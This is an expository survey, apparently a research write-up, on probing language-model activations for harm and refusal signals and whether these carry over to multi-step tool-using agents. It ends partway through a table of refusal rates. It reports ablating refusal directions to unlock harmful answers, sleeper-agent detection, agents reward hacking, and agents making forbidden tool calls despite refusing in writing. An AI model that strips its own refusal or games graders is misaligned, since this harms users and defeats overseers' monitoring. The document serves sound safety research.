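# Internal risk signals in language model agents: whether they carry over from single-turn models and change across turns

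## How safety is read from a model's activations, and what an agent adds

A language model agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a mailbox. The model writes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. An agent can delete files and send messages as well as write about them, so the people who run one would like a warning before it does something harmful. That warning might come from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers have learned to find signs in these activations that a request is harmful and signs that the model is about to refuse it.

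Nearly all of this work comes from the single-turn setting, where the model gets one prompt and gives one reply, with no feedback from an environment. An agent may take dozens of steps on a task, and by the end most of the text it reads is tool output and the record of its own earlier actions. Researchers don't yet know whether the single-turn signs still work there, or whether any internal sign of risk changes as a task moves towards harm. Both answers depend on what such a sign is and on the methods researchers use to obtain it, which are simple enough to work through by hand.

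### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, of which a model of modest size has about thirty. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings information into a token's vector from the tokens before it, so that a pronoun, say, can pick up what it refers to. The other part, a small network known as a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this as

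$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big),$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. It follows, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out, that the vector at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added on the way. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and starts again.

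The subscript $1{:}i$ means that a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones. The end of a prompt is therefore the first place where a hidden state can reflect the whole prompt, and most studies take their readings there. For the same reason, adding new text leaves the hidden states of earlier text unchanged. When an agent's context grows, the model computes hidden states for the new tokens, which draw on the earlier states through attention, and no stored memory inside the model changes.

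In a chat model, a template adds a few marker tokens after the user's last word to close the user's message and open the reply. These tokens have no content of their own, but attention can gather information from the whole request into them.

### Directions, probes and AUROC

To look for harmfulness in hidden states, a researcher can collect some harmful and some benign requests, record one hidden state $h$ for each, always at the same layer and the same token position, and subtract one average from the other:

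$$r = \mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}, \qquad \mu_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} h(x_k), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

The result is a direction, a fixed vector that represents a concept, in this case harm. The projection of any hidden state $h$ onto this harm direction, $h \cdot \hat r$, is a number that measures how far the state lies towards the harmful side.

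Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of several thousand. Harmful requests A and B give $(3,6)$ and $(5,4)$, with mean $(4,5)$. Benign requests C and D give $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$, with mean $(1,1)$. The difference between the means is $r=(3,4)$, which has length 5, so the unit vector is $\hat r=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Of two new requests, E is harmful but disguised, and F is an innocent question full of alarming words.

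| Request | Hidden state | Projection on $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | (3, 6) | 6.6 |
| B, harmful | (5, 4) | 6.2 |
| C, benign | (0, 2) | 1.6 |
| D, benign | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| E, harmful in disguise | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| F, benign but alarming | (1, 3) | 3.0 |

A linear probe reaches much the same place by training. It is a small classifier that computes

$$g(h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

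and treats the result as the probability that $h$ is harmful. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_k \big[y_k\log g(h_k)+(1-y_k)\log(1-g(h_k))\big]$, where $y_k$ is 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. Start with $w$ and $b$ at zero, so that every request scores 0.5. The first training step moves $w$ along $\sum_k (y_k-0.5)\,h_k$, which for A to D comes to $(3,4)$: the difference of means again. With a step size of 0.1 the weights become $(0.3,\,0.4)$. A now scores 0.96, but C still scores 0.69, so the next steps lower $b$ and adjust $w$, giving most weight to the examples that the probe still has wrong. A probe with weights $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $b=-3.9$, which puts the boundary halfway between the two means, gives A a probability of 0.94 and C one of 0.09.

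The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. The six requests make nine pairs of one harmful and one benign request, and the harmful request scores higher in every pair except E and F, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. In practice, researchers compute it on requests they didn't use to find the direction. The AUROC doesn't determine where to set the boundary. At 3.9, the probe misses E, one of the three harmful requests, but a boundary low enough to catch E also flags F, which is benign.

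Very high scores also need scrutiny. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector used a direction in activation space derived from prompts unrelated to the trigger, in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. It still identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to triggered and ordinary inputs lying so far apart in activation space that many directions would have separated them.

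### Changing an activation to see what it does

A high AUROC shows that the hidden states contain information about a property, but not that the model uses that information. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden states during a computation and see whether the output changes.

Ablation removes a direction (or a set of neurons) from the computation. For a direction the formula is

$$h' = h-(h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r,$$

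which sets the projection to zero and leaves the rest of the vector alone. It turns A from $(3,6)$ into $(-0.96,\,0.72)$. It turns C from $(0,2)$ into $(-0.96,\,0.72)$ as well. If the model went on refusing A and answering C after that, the difference would have to reach its output by some other route. Steering adds a vector instead, $h'=h+\alpha r$, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. At $\alpha=1$ it carries C to $(3,6)$, exactly where A stood.

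Patching overwrites an activation in one run with its value from another. The researcher runs request B, stores its hidden state, then runs request C and replaces C's $(0,2)$ with B's $(5,4)$. If the model now refuses C, the patched activation was enough to cause the refusal. A narrower version replaces only the component along a chosen direction. This changes C's state to $(2.76,\,5.68)$ without carrying over any other differences between B and C.

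A small extension of the example shows that a probe can read information the model does not use. Suppose the next layer makes the model refuse whenever the first number exceeds 2.5 and ignores the second number. The model then refuses A and B and answers C and D. The second number still separates the harmful pair (6 and 4) from the benign pair (2 and 0), so a probe on that number alone reaches an AUROC of 1 on these four requests, but erasing it would not change which requests the model refuses. Ablating $\hat r$ does stop the refusals, because it also lowers the first number, to $-0.96$ for A and 1.28 for B. So even a successful ablation shows only that something along the direction matters, and that may not be the property the researcher named the direction after.

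This gap also appears in real models. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the representations of BERT, an earlier language model, and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model needed it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that a complicated probe may compute a feature that the network never uses. Conversely, a probe with low accuracy does not show that the information is absent, as Barez and colleagues note, and a model that behaves the same after an ablation may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

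Barez and colleagues accept that a monitor used for detection doesn't need to identify causes, as long as the information is present. This is reasonable when the monitored text resembles the text the probe was trained on. That condition is harder to meet with an agent, because a property that merely accompanied harmfulness in short chat prompts has no particular reason to accompany it in a directory listing or an error message.

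### One refusal direction, then several

Modern work on the subject starts with a study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, which covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between the mean activations on the two sets, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. They kept the direction that performed best on a small validation set. When they ablated this direction at all layers and tokens, the models answered many of the harmful requests they had refused before. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests; for example, Gemma 7B declined to give the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

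The effect was strong but uneven. The team also tested models with the ablation built permanently into their weights on a standard set of harmful requests. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of them with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B.

The yoga reply points to an ambiguity in what such a contrast measures. Chat models refuse most harmful instructions and answer most harmless ones, so comparing the two sets cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated them using harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful requests mostly grouped with other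 harmful requests, and refused harmless requests with other harmless ones. At the end of the template, requests grouped by whether the model accepted or refused them. Removing the template tokens also changed the model's behaviour, cutting Llama 3's refusal of harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

A harm direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama 2, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Steering along either could make a model refuse, so refusals alone could not show whether the two directions represented different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the prompt could cause harm. A judgement of harm should then produce "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse should produce "No". When they steered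 harmless requests along the harm direction, answers moved from "No" to "Certainly"; along the refusal direction, they mostly stayed at "No". The test is well designed, but it relies on a few fixed answer words and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The same team also fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harm reading from their activations hardly changed.

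This is the most useful of the single-turn results for monitoring an agent, because it means that a model can comply with a request while its hidden states still mark the request as harmful. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern when models have access to tools.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. It used gradient descent, instead of averaging prompts, to search for vectors that raise the chance of refusal when added and that, when ablated, unlock harmful requests while leaving harmless ones alone. It found cones of such vectors, sets of the form $\lambda_1 b_1+\dots+\lambda_N b_N$ with every $\lambda_i\ge 0$ and the $b_i$ orthogonal, in which every direction controls refusal.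 It also showed that orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent, because the layers are non-linear and ablating one direction can change the projection on another in later layers.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal. Steering with any of the directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect on refusal rates. At the strength reported for Gemma, each one brought refusal to between 92 and 100% on harmful prompts and between 93 and 100% on benign prompts. The manner of refusing differed, with a moral objection in one case and confusion in another. The directions' effects differed more under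 ablation. Ablating most single-category directions undid few refusals on a mixed test set, though some worked well on one model or another. Ablating a direction computed from all eleven categories undid 87.1% of refusals on Qwen, 69.5% on Llama and 81.1% on Gemma.

Adjusting one vector is therefore enough to turn refusal up or down, but a single direction does not account for what the model represents, and a monitor depends on that representation. Studies also use the name "refusal direction" for the results of different subtractions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, uses a different contrast from Arditi and colleagues but otherwise follows their method.

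| Study | Average over | Minus average over |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | harmful instructions | harmless instructions |
| Zhao and colleagues | refused instructions | accepted instructions |
| Joad and colleagues | prompts that call for one kind of refusal | benign prompts |
| *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* | refused prompts | prompts the model did not refuse |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | harmful requests the model refused | harmful requests it complied with |

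Only the contrast in the last row holds harmfulness fixed by design. In the first row, the two sides of the contrast differ in harmfulness, and the vector is named for its effect on behaviour.

### The agent loop

An agent changes the input to all of these methods. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, give a compact definition. In the single-turn setting there is an input $x$ and one output $a$, and the record ends there. An agent starts from the context $c_0=(x)$, which holds the task instruction and the system prompt, and then goes round a loop. At step $t$ the model draws an action from a distribution $\pi$ that depends on everything in the context so far:

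$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot\mid c_{t-1}).$$

The environment carries the action out and returns an observation $o_t$, such as the output of a command, which depends on that action and on what went before it. Action and observation both go onto the end of the context,

$$c_t=(c_{t-1},\,a_t,\,o_t),$$

and the model draws the next action, $a_{t+1}$, from $\pi(\,\cdot\mid c_t)$, so that it depends on the longer text. One action with its observation is a step, and the full record $(x,a_1,o_1,\dots,a_T,o_T)$ is the trajectory. Steps are not turns in the conversational sense, since a single message from a user can set off fifty of them. The hidden state that a monitor reads before action $a_t$ is the one at the last token of $c_{t-1}$, so there is a new reading at every step.

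Luo and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a script. An agent creates an empty file and makes it executable, both of which are routine steps. Later the agent writes commands into the file, which may make a nightly backup or send the machine's passwords to a stranger. In the second case, the first two steps were part of an attack.

How much a probe can detect at the second step depends on where the harm comes from. If the user asked for the theft at the outset, the request is in $c_0$, and a probe that fires early is only doing single-turn detection on a longer text. But the user may have asked only for a backup, with the malicious commands arriving later in a file that the agent downloads. Until the agent reads those commands, the context can match that of an honest backup task token for token, even if the file is already on disk. A hidden state is a fixed function of the context,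 so the two tasks then have identical hidden states and no probe can tell them apart. Whether the model's activations register the danger once the commands are in the context is an empirical question.

Choosing which tokens to read also becomes harder. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) examined this problem within single prompts. Probes that read only the final token caught about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests on three models. When the same requests were embedded in jailbreak text, such as role play, the rate fell to 72.2% on Llama, 86.9% on Mistral and 63.6% on OLMo. In every missed case where Doda could locate the original request within the jailbreak text, the same probe fired on the request's own tokens. However, using the highest score anywhere in the prompt flagged all the benign test prompts as well as all the jailbreaks. A model of how hidden states change from token to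 token recovered 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the Llama probe had missed, and it flagged 9.5% of the benign prompts, compared with 23% for the final-token probe.

Those prompts each contained one harmful request inside one wrapper. An agent's context may hold thousands of tokens of logs and code between the relevant sentence and the token where the monitor takes its reading, and that token may follow a tool result instead of a user's question. Causal methods have a similar problem. Most techniques for tracing a computation through a model explain how it produced one token, and Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens among the hard cases. If the projection on a harm direction rises between the empty file and the finished script, possible causes include the new commands, the length of the context, and the kind of text that comes last.

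## What would count as an internal risk state that evolves

A language model's hidden states depend only on the text in its context, so it has no separate place to keep a running tally of risk. To save time, most systems store the keys and values that attention uses for earlier tokens, but this cache adds no information. If an operator deleted it and fed the same text back in, the hidden states would be the same apart from rounding.

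An agent therefore keeps information over a long task outside the network, in conversation history, databases and files, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes. Some agents also compact their context when it grows too long, replacing it with a shorter version. The paper cites real incidents in which compaction discarded the user's safety constraints and the agent then took destructive actions that violated them. Compaction also removed whatever the hidden states had encoded about those constraints.

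So "evolves" can't refer to a quantity that the model keeps and updates. Let $f$ be the computation that turns a context into a hidden state at the chosen layer and token, and $g$ the projection or probe that turns this state into a score. The reading before action $a_t$ is

$$s_t = g\big(f(c_{t-1})\big).$$

Both $f$ and $g$ stay the same throughout the task, and only the context changes. An evolving risk state is then a series of readings $s_1, s_2, \dots$ that changes as the context grows, and does so because of what has happened in the task. Adding up the changes between steps doesn't give the model a memory, because the intermediate terms cancel and leave only the difference between the latest state and the first (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*).

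The evidence must also show that the risk score changes when the risk does. Showing that hidden states depend on history is not enough, because they always do. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token, and that this remains true after training. An extra comma in the first message will therefore leave some trace fifty steps later. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) relies on a property of this kind to reconstruct a prompt from its hidden states.

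### Three hypotheses

Suppose an agent manages a company's files. The user first either asks it to tidy up the server or says that some records must disappear before the auditors arrive. After several routine steps, the user asks the agent either to report the size of the archive folder or to delete the folder permanently. A risk score might behave in at least three ways here.

Under the persistence hypothesis, later scores still reflect how harmful the first request was. If the user mentioned the auditors, the score starts high and stays high while the agent lists directories. Under the current-content hypothesis, each score reflects only the latest message, so it jumps at the word "delete" and drops when the next tool result is a harmless list of file names. Under the combination hypothesis, the score reflects all the messages together, so the same deletion scores higher after the remark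 about auditors than after the request to tidy up.

The hypotheses also make different predictions when the danger appears late. If an agent is making an ordinary backup and downloads a script that contains malicious commands, persistence predicts that the score stays low to the end, and current content predicts a brief spike. Combination predicts that the score rises, stays up while the agent is still on course to run the script, and falls if the agent deletes the script without running it. Checking for the fall is useful because a score that only rises could simply reflect how many alarming words have appeared.

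In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's activations were from its usual assistant persona over the course of conversations. This distance depended mostly on the latest user message and much less on the model's previous position. The result fits the current-content hypothesis, although it measured persona, not risk. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that harm directions generally separated attacks from benign conversations better in late turns than in early ones. This could reflect accumulation, but the current-content hypothesis would predict the same result if the late messages were more harmful in themselves, as they may be because some of these attacks work by escalating.

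### A two-by-two design

A researcher can separate these explanations by varying the history and the current message independently. In the file example, this gives four conversations, and the researcher reads the score at the same token after the final message in each. The scores below are invented.

| History | Current message | Persistence | Current content | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
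| Safe (tidy up) | Safe (folder size) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe (tidy up) | Risky (delete) | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Risky (auditors) | Safe (folder size) | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Risky (auditors) | Risky (delete) | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Comparing the second row with the fourth holds the message fixed and changes only the history. The score rises by 6 under persistence, by nothing under current content and by 5 under combination. To separate persistence from combination, one also needs to know whether the current message matters more after a risky history than after a safe one. With the first letter for history, the second for the current message, and $R$ and $S$ for risky and safe, this is the interaction

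$$I=(s_{RR}-s_{RS})-(s_{SR}-s_{SS}).$$

It comes to $(7-7)-(1-1)=0$ under persistence, $(7-1)-(7-1)=0$ under current content, and $(9-2)-(4-1)=4$ under combination.

A real result could fall between these patterns. Scores of 1, 4, 4 and 7 would show an effect of history and an effect of the message, but no interaction. A readout could produce them by adding up alarming content wherever it occurs, without reflecting that the deletion serves the purpose the user stated at the beginning. The interaction also depends on the scale. If a probe's values before the final sigmoid are −4, −2, −2 and 0, they are additive. As probabilities they become 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, with an interaction of 0.28 that comes entirely from the sigmoid. Researchers should therefore calculate $I$ on projections or on values before the sigmoid.

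The hardest version uses a history and a message that are each harmless alone. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later asks to cut vegetables for a cold dish on the same board. The request is dangerous only because of the chicken, and it would be fine if the user had washed the board in between. A score that only persisted from earlier turns, or only reflected the current message, would have no reason to differ between the washed and unwashed versions, so a difference would be strong evidence that the score combines the two. *DailySafe* contains 195 everyday cases of this type, and human reviewers checked that the critical request looked benign and that the history was needed to see the risk. The 16 models tested handled between 2.9% and 92.7% of the cases safely. The better models evidently use the history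 in their answers, but these results measure behaviour and don't show whether any particular internal score follows the risk.

Behaviour can also depend on history for reasons other than risk. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 models the same decision after a record of three earlier actions, and varied how many were unsafe. When the instructions also told the model to stay consistent with its past strategy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an unsafe option in 44% of scenarios after one unsafe action and in 98% after two. It never chose one after three unsafe actions without that instruction. The instruction had little effect on any model after three safe actions. A model that simply continues a pattern would show this strong interaction between history and instruction without any internal estimate of danger.

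### Six tests

The claim that an agent has an internal risk state, and that this state evolves, should pass six tests:

1. The score depends on the history when the current message is identical.
2. It changes by more than benign drift, the change that occurs over harmless trajectories.
3. Its meaning stays stable across turns.
4. It predicts later actions better than the transcript does.
5. Changing it alters later actions more than matched random changes do.
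6. The researcher measures it in the acting model.

A monitor can be worth running without passing all six. The tests are for the stronger claim about what happens inside the agent.

The two-by-two design provides the first test, provided that the two histories differ only in risk. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) shows how difficult this is. In its main experiment, researchers took nearly 3,000 conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. This also made the history much shorter, so they had to test the effect of length separately. A study of risk would need edits of equal length, as well as edits unrelated to the danger, to show how much the score moves after any change. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026), shuffling the earlier parts of an attack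 while keeping its final query made models comply less, which suggests that order matters as well as content. That study also measured behaviour, whereas the test requires a change in the risk score.

The second test needs harmless trajectories of the same length, with the same tools and kinds of message. Suppose the score rises from 2 to 6 in a trajectory that ends in harm and from 2 to 5 in a matched harmless one. Only 1 point of the 4-point rise can then count as evidence of risk:

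$$\Delta=(s_T-s_1)_{\text{risky}}-(s_T-s_1)_{\text{benign}}=4-3=1.$$

Wang and colleagues found that position in the trajectory and the type of tool affect the readings even when nothing is wrong, so the comparison is necessary.

Even with matching, a direction derived from opening requests may separate harmful from benign contexts at the first turn but respond mainly to something else, such as willingness to comply, at the tenth. The third test requires labelled harmful and benign contexts at every turn, and the same readout must separate them with roughly the same boundary. A high AUROC at each turn is not enough, because AUROC compares different trajectories at one moment. If harmful trajectories always scored 5 and benign ones always scored 1, AUROC would be 1 at every turn even though no score had changed. It would also be 1 at every turn if both groups' scores drifted upwards together,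 but a boundary set at the first turn would then eventually flag every benign trajectory.

The fourth test may look impossible to pass. A hidden state is a function of the context, so it can't contain more information about the agent's next action than the context does. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another,

$$I(a_t;\,h_t)\le I(a_t;\,c_{t-1}),$$

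where $h_t$ is the hidden state read before action $a_t$. But anyone reading the transcript has to guess what this particular model will make of it, and the hidden state is partway through working that out. "Better than the transcript" thus means better than a capable text-only monitor that sees the same context up to the same step.

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) comes closer to this test than most studies. Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Wilhelm and Kao ran fine-tuned agents in a text-based household game with added actions, such as choosing an easy grader, and used readings from each step to predict whether the next action would be bad. They measured the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which for random ranking equals the share of bad actions in the data. For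 the Qwen agents, a reward-hacking score computed from activations improved on random ranking by only 0.020, while entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, improved on it by 0.102. Combining all the internal readings with facts about the situation, such as the step number and the previous action, gave an improvement of 0.164.

For explicit cheating, which was much rarer, the activation score alone improved on random ranking by 0.109, and adding everything else raised this only to 0.111. The activation score was a fairly good guide to the behaviour it was built to detect but a poor guide to bad actions in general. However, the facts about the situation were only a short list of features, so this is a weaker test than a comparison with a model that reads the whole transcript.

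An internal score can predict risk even if the agent doesn't use it to choose actions. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* describes agents that often call a disk-erasing command dangerous when asked, yet are likely to miss such risks in a trajectory or even run the command themselves. The fifth test is therefore to change the score and see whether the agent's actions change. Steering against the reward-hacking direction reduced cheating in some of Wilhelm and Kao's agents, but they compared these runs with unsteered ones, so any push of the same size might have reduced cheating by disrupting the agents' plans.

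*SafeDepth* (2026) includes an example of a control for this, though only for single prompts. Transferring a hidden state from a harmful request into a run on a benign task gave the answer a refusal-like opening, but the model still went on with the benign task. Using a random vector of the same norm instead had no such effect. Random vectors are a fairly weak control because, in thousands of dimensions, most of them barely overlap with anything the model uses. A stricter control would steer along a direction for an unrelated property that is known to affect behaviour.

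The test is more complicated for agents because it concerns later actions. If a researcher changes the hidden states at step 5 and the altered values stay in the cache, tokens at step 6 can still draw on them. If the system instead clears the cache and recomputes everything from text before starting step 6, the altered values are lost, and the change can affect the rest of the task only through what the agent wrote or did at step 5. A careful experiment would run both versions, because only the first can show an effect that passes from one internal state to another.

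The sixth test excludes observer models, whose hidden states may give a good warning but play no part in choosing the action. The test allows researchers to take readings after the run by replaying a saved trajectory through the agent's own model, since the same context produces the same hidden states. The replay must contain every token the agent saw, including the system prompt and template markers, because a cleaned-up transcript would change the context.

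### Risk in the environment

An agent's situation can become more dangerous without any risk-related change inside the model. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, hypothesizes that an agent's actions can move the system it works on into risky states, which can make further risky actions more likely. The paper formalizes this using a Markov decision process, in which the environment's next state depends on its current state and the agent's action. It reports observing this effect in an experiment inspired by traffic monitoring.

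A small invented example shows how little this requires of the model. Suppose an agent takes a risky action with probability 0.1 when its environment is safe and 0.4 when it is risky, and that the environment is risky at the next step exactly when the last action was. Starting from a safe environment, the probability of a risky action is 0.1 at the first step. At the second it is

$$0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.4=0.13,$$

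at the third 0.139, and it levels off at about 0.143. The danger has grown by more than 40%, yet the agent has followed one fixed rule throughout. Its hidden states must differ between the two environments, or it couldn't behave differently in them, but the difference might be only that one observation contains an error message and the other doesn't.

An agent can also have a higher internal score than another and still cheat less. In Wilhelm and Kao's experiments, the Qwen agent fine-tuned only on reward hacking had the highest average reward-hacking score of the Qwen agents, but it cheated much less than one fine-tuned on a mixture of benign and reward-hacking data. They also note that a strong internal tendency may never appear in an agent's behavior if the environment offers no opportunity to cheat. A study of evolving risk therefore needs a separate record of the environment's state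 at each step, including which files exist, what permissions the agent has, and what it can still undo. Without that record, a flat score could mean that the model failed to detect a danger or that there was none.

### Change within a single response

Hidden states also change while a model writes one reply. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) applied probes to seven reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They scored every token of the prompt and the reasoning, and used the resulting curve, which they call a probe trajectory, to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. The trajectory covers a single exchange, with no tool results or new messages, so any change during the reasoning comes from the model's processing of the prompt and its own words.

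These movements can be large. When the probe read one token at a time, its output changed by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a signal like this, a difference of 0.2 between steps 3 and 8 of an agent's task would mean very little if each reading came from one token. On one standard test set, probes that combined readings by taking the maximum over the text reached an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.72 for probes that read only the last token.

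Taking a maximum, however, makes the readout itself retain information from earlier hidden states. To draw their curves, Chrabąszcz and colleagues converted each hidden state into a shorter list of features and kept each feature's highest value so far. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are two features and the score is the first minus the second.

| Token | Features | Score from this token | Highest values so far | Score from highest values |
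|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (4, 1) | 3 | (4, 1) | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | −3 | (4, 3) | 1 |

At the third token the hidden state alone gives −3, but the curve shows 1 because it still includes the 4 from the second token. The curve can fall, as it does here, but part of its persistence comes from the formula. This matters when a researcher wants to know whether the model's own state persists, but not for predicting a harmful answer.

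Keeping the highest score so far, instead of the highest value of each feature, is even riskier because the resulting curve can never fall. Scoring by the maximum flagged every harmless prompt in Doda's tests. An agent's context is much longer than those prompts, so a running maximum would probably reach the top of the scale early in almost any task and stay there. To study change across turns, a researcher should restart the readout at each step, using only the tokens added since the previous action, and compare the result with the same calculation on harmless trajectories.

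## The same harmful request in chat and with tools

An agent's context differs from a chat prompt even before the agent acts, because it includes the name, purpose and arguments of every tool the agent may use. Researchers can therefore test how well single-turn signals carry over without running a long trajectory. They give a model the same harmful request with and without tools, and compare its behaviour and hidden states.

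Evidence about behaviour came first. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six frontier models requests for forbidden actions in regulated fields, such as reading patient records. All six sometimes refused in writing but made the forbidden tool call in the same run. Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79.3% of the runs in which it refused in writing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 7.2%. Even under a system prompt that urged caution, the six models produced 219 such cases. Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they look, because the scoring used the final message, which comes after all the tool calls, so a model may have looked up the data and then declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesise that writing text and choosing tool calls are partly separate processes inside a model, and that safety training has mainly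 shaped the writing, but behaviour alone cannot confirm this.

Their models always had tools, so the study doesn't show what tools change. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares behavior with and without tools in a simulated bank that forbids transfers above $1,000 and splitting larger payments to get round the limit. When Llama 3.1 70B could only write, it never gave advice that broke the rules. With a transfer tool, it attempted or completed forbidden transfers in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on how the request was framed. But a model without tools cannot make a transfer, so this partly compares advice with action. The design also doesn't separate the effect of seeing a tool from the effect of being free to use it.

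### From plain chat to a tool call in five conditions

Rodríguez and colleagues separated these two changes. They tested eight open-weight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks that supplies the simulated tools each task needs. One request is to book a hotel and tell the user's clients where to collect their drugs. Qwen3-32B refused this request in chat, but when it had tools, it searched for hotels, fetched the clients' addresses and e-mailed them all.

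Each request appeared in five conditions:

| Condition | System prompt | Tools in the context | Instruction after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Helpful assistant | No | Answer in plain English |
| Agent framing | Autonomous assistant, told to act through tools | No | Answer in plain English |
| Exposure, neutral | Autonomous assistant | Yes | Answer in plain English |
| Exposure, urged | Autonomous assistant, told to act through tools | Yes | Answer in plain English |
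| Tool action | Autonomous assistant, told to act through tools | Yes | Call the tools |

The two exposure conditions are the important addition. The model can see the tools it would need for the harmful task, but the user has asked for a written answer. The percentages of harmful requests that each model refused, averaged over three wordings of the final instruction, were:

| Model | Chat | Agent framing | Exposure, neutral | Exposure, urged | Tool action |
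|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

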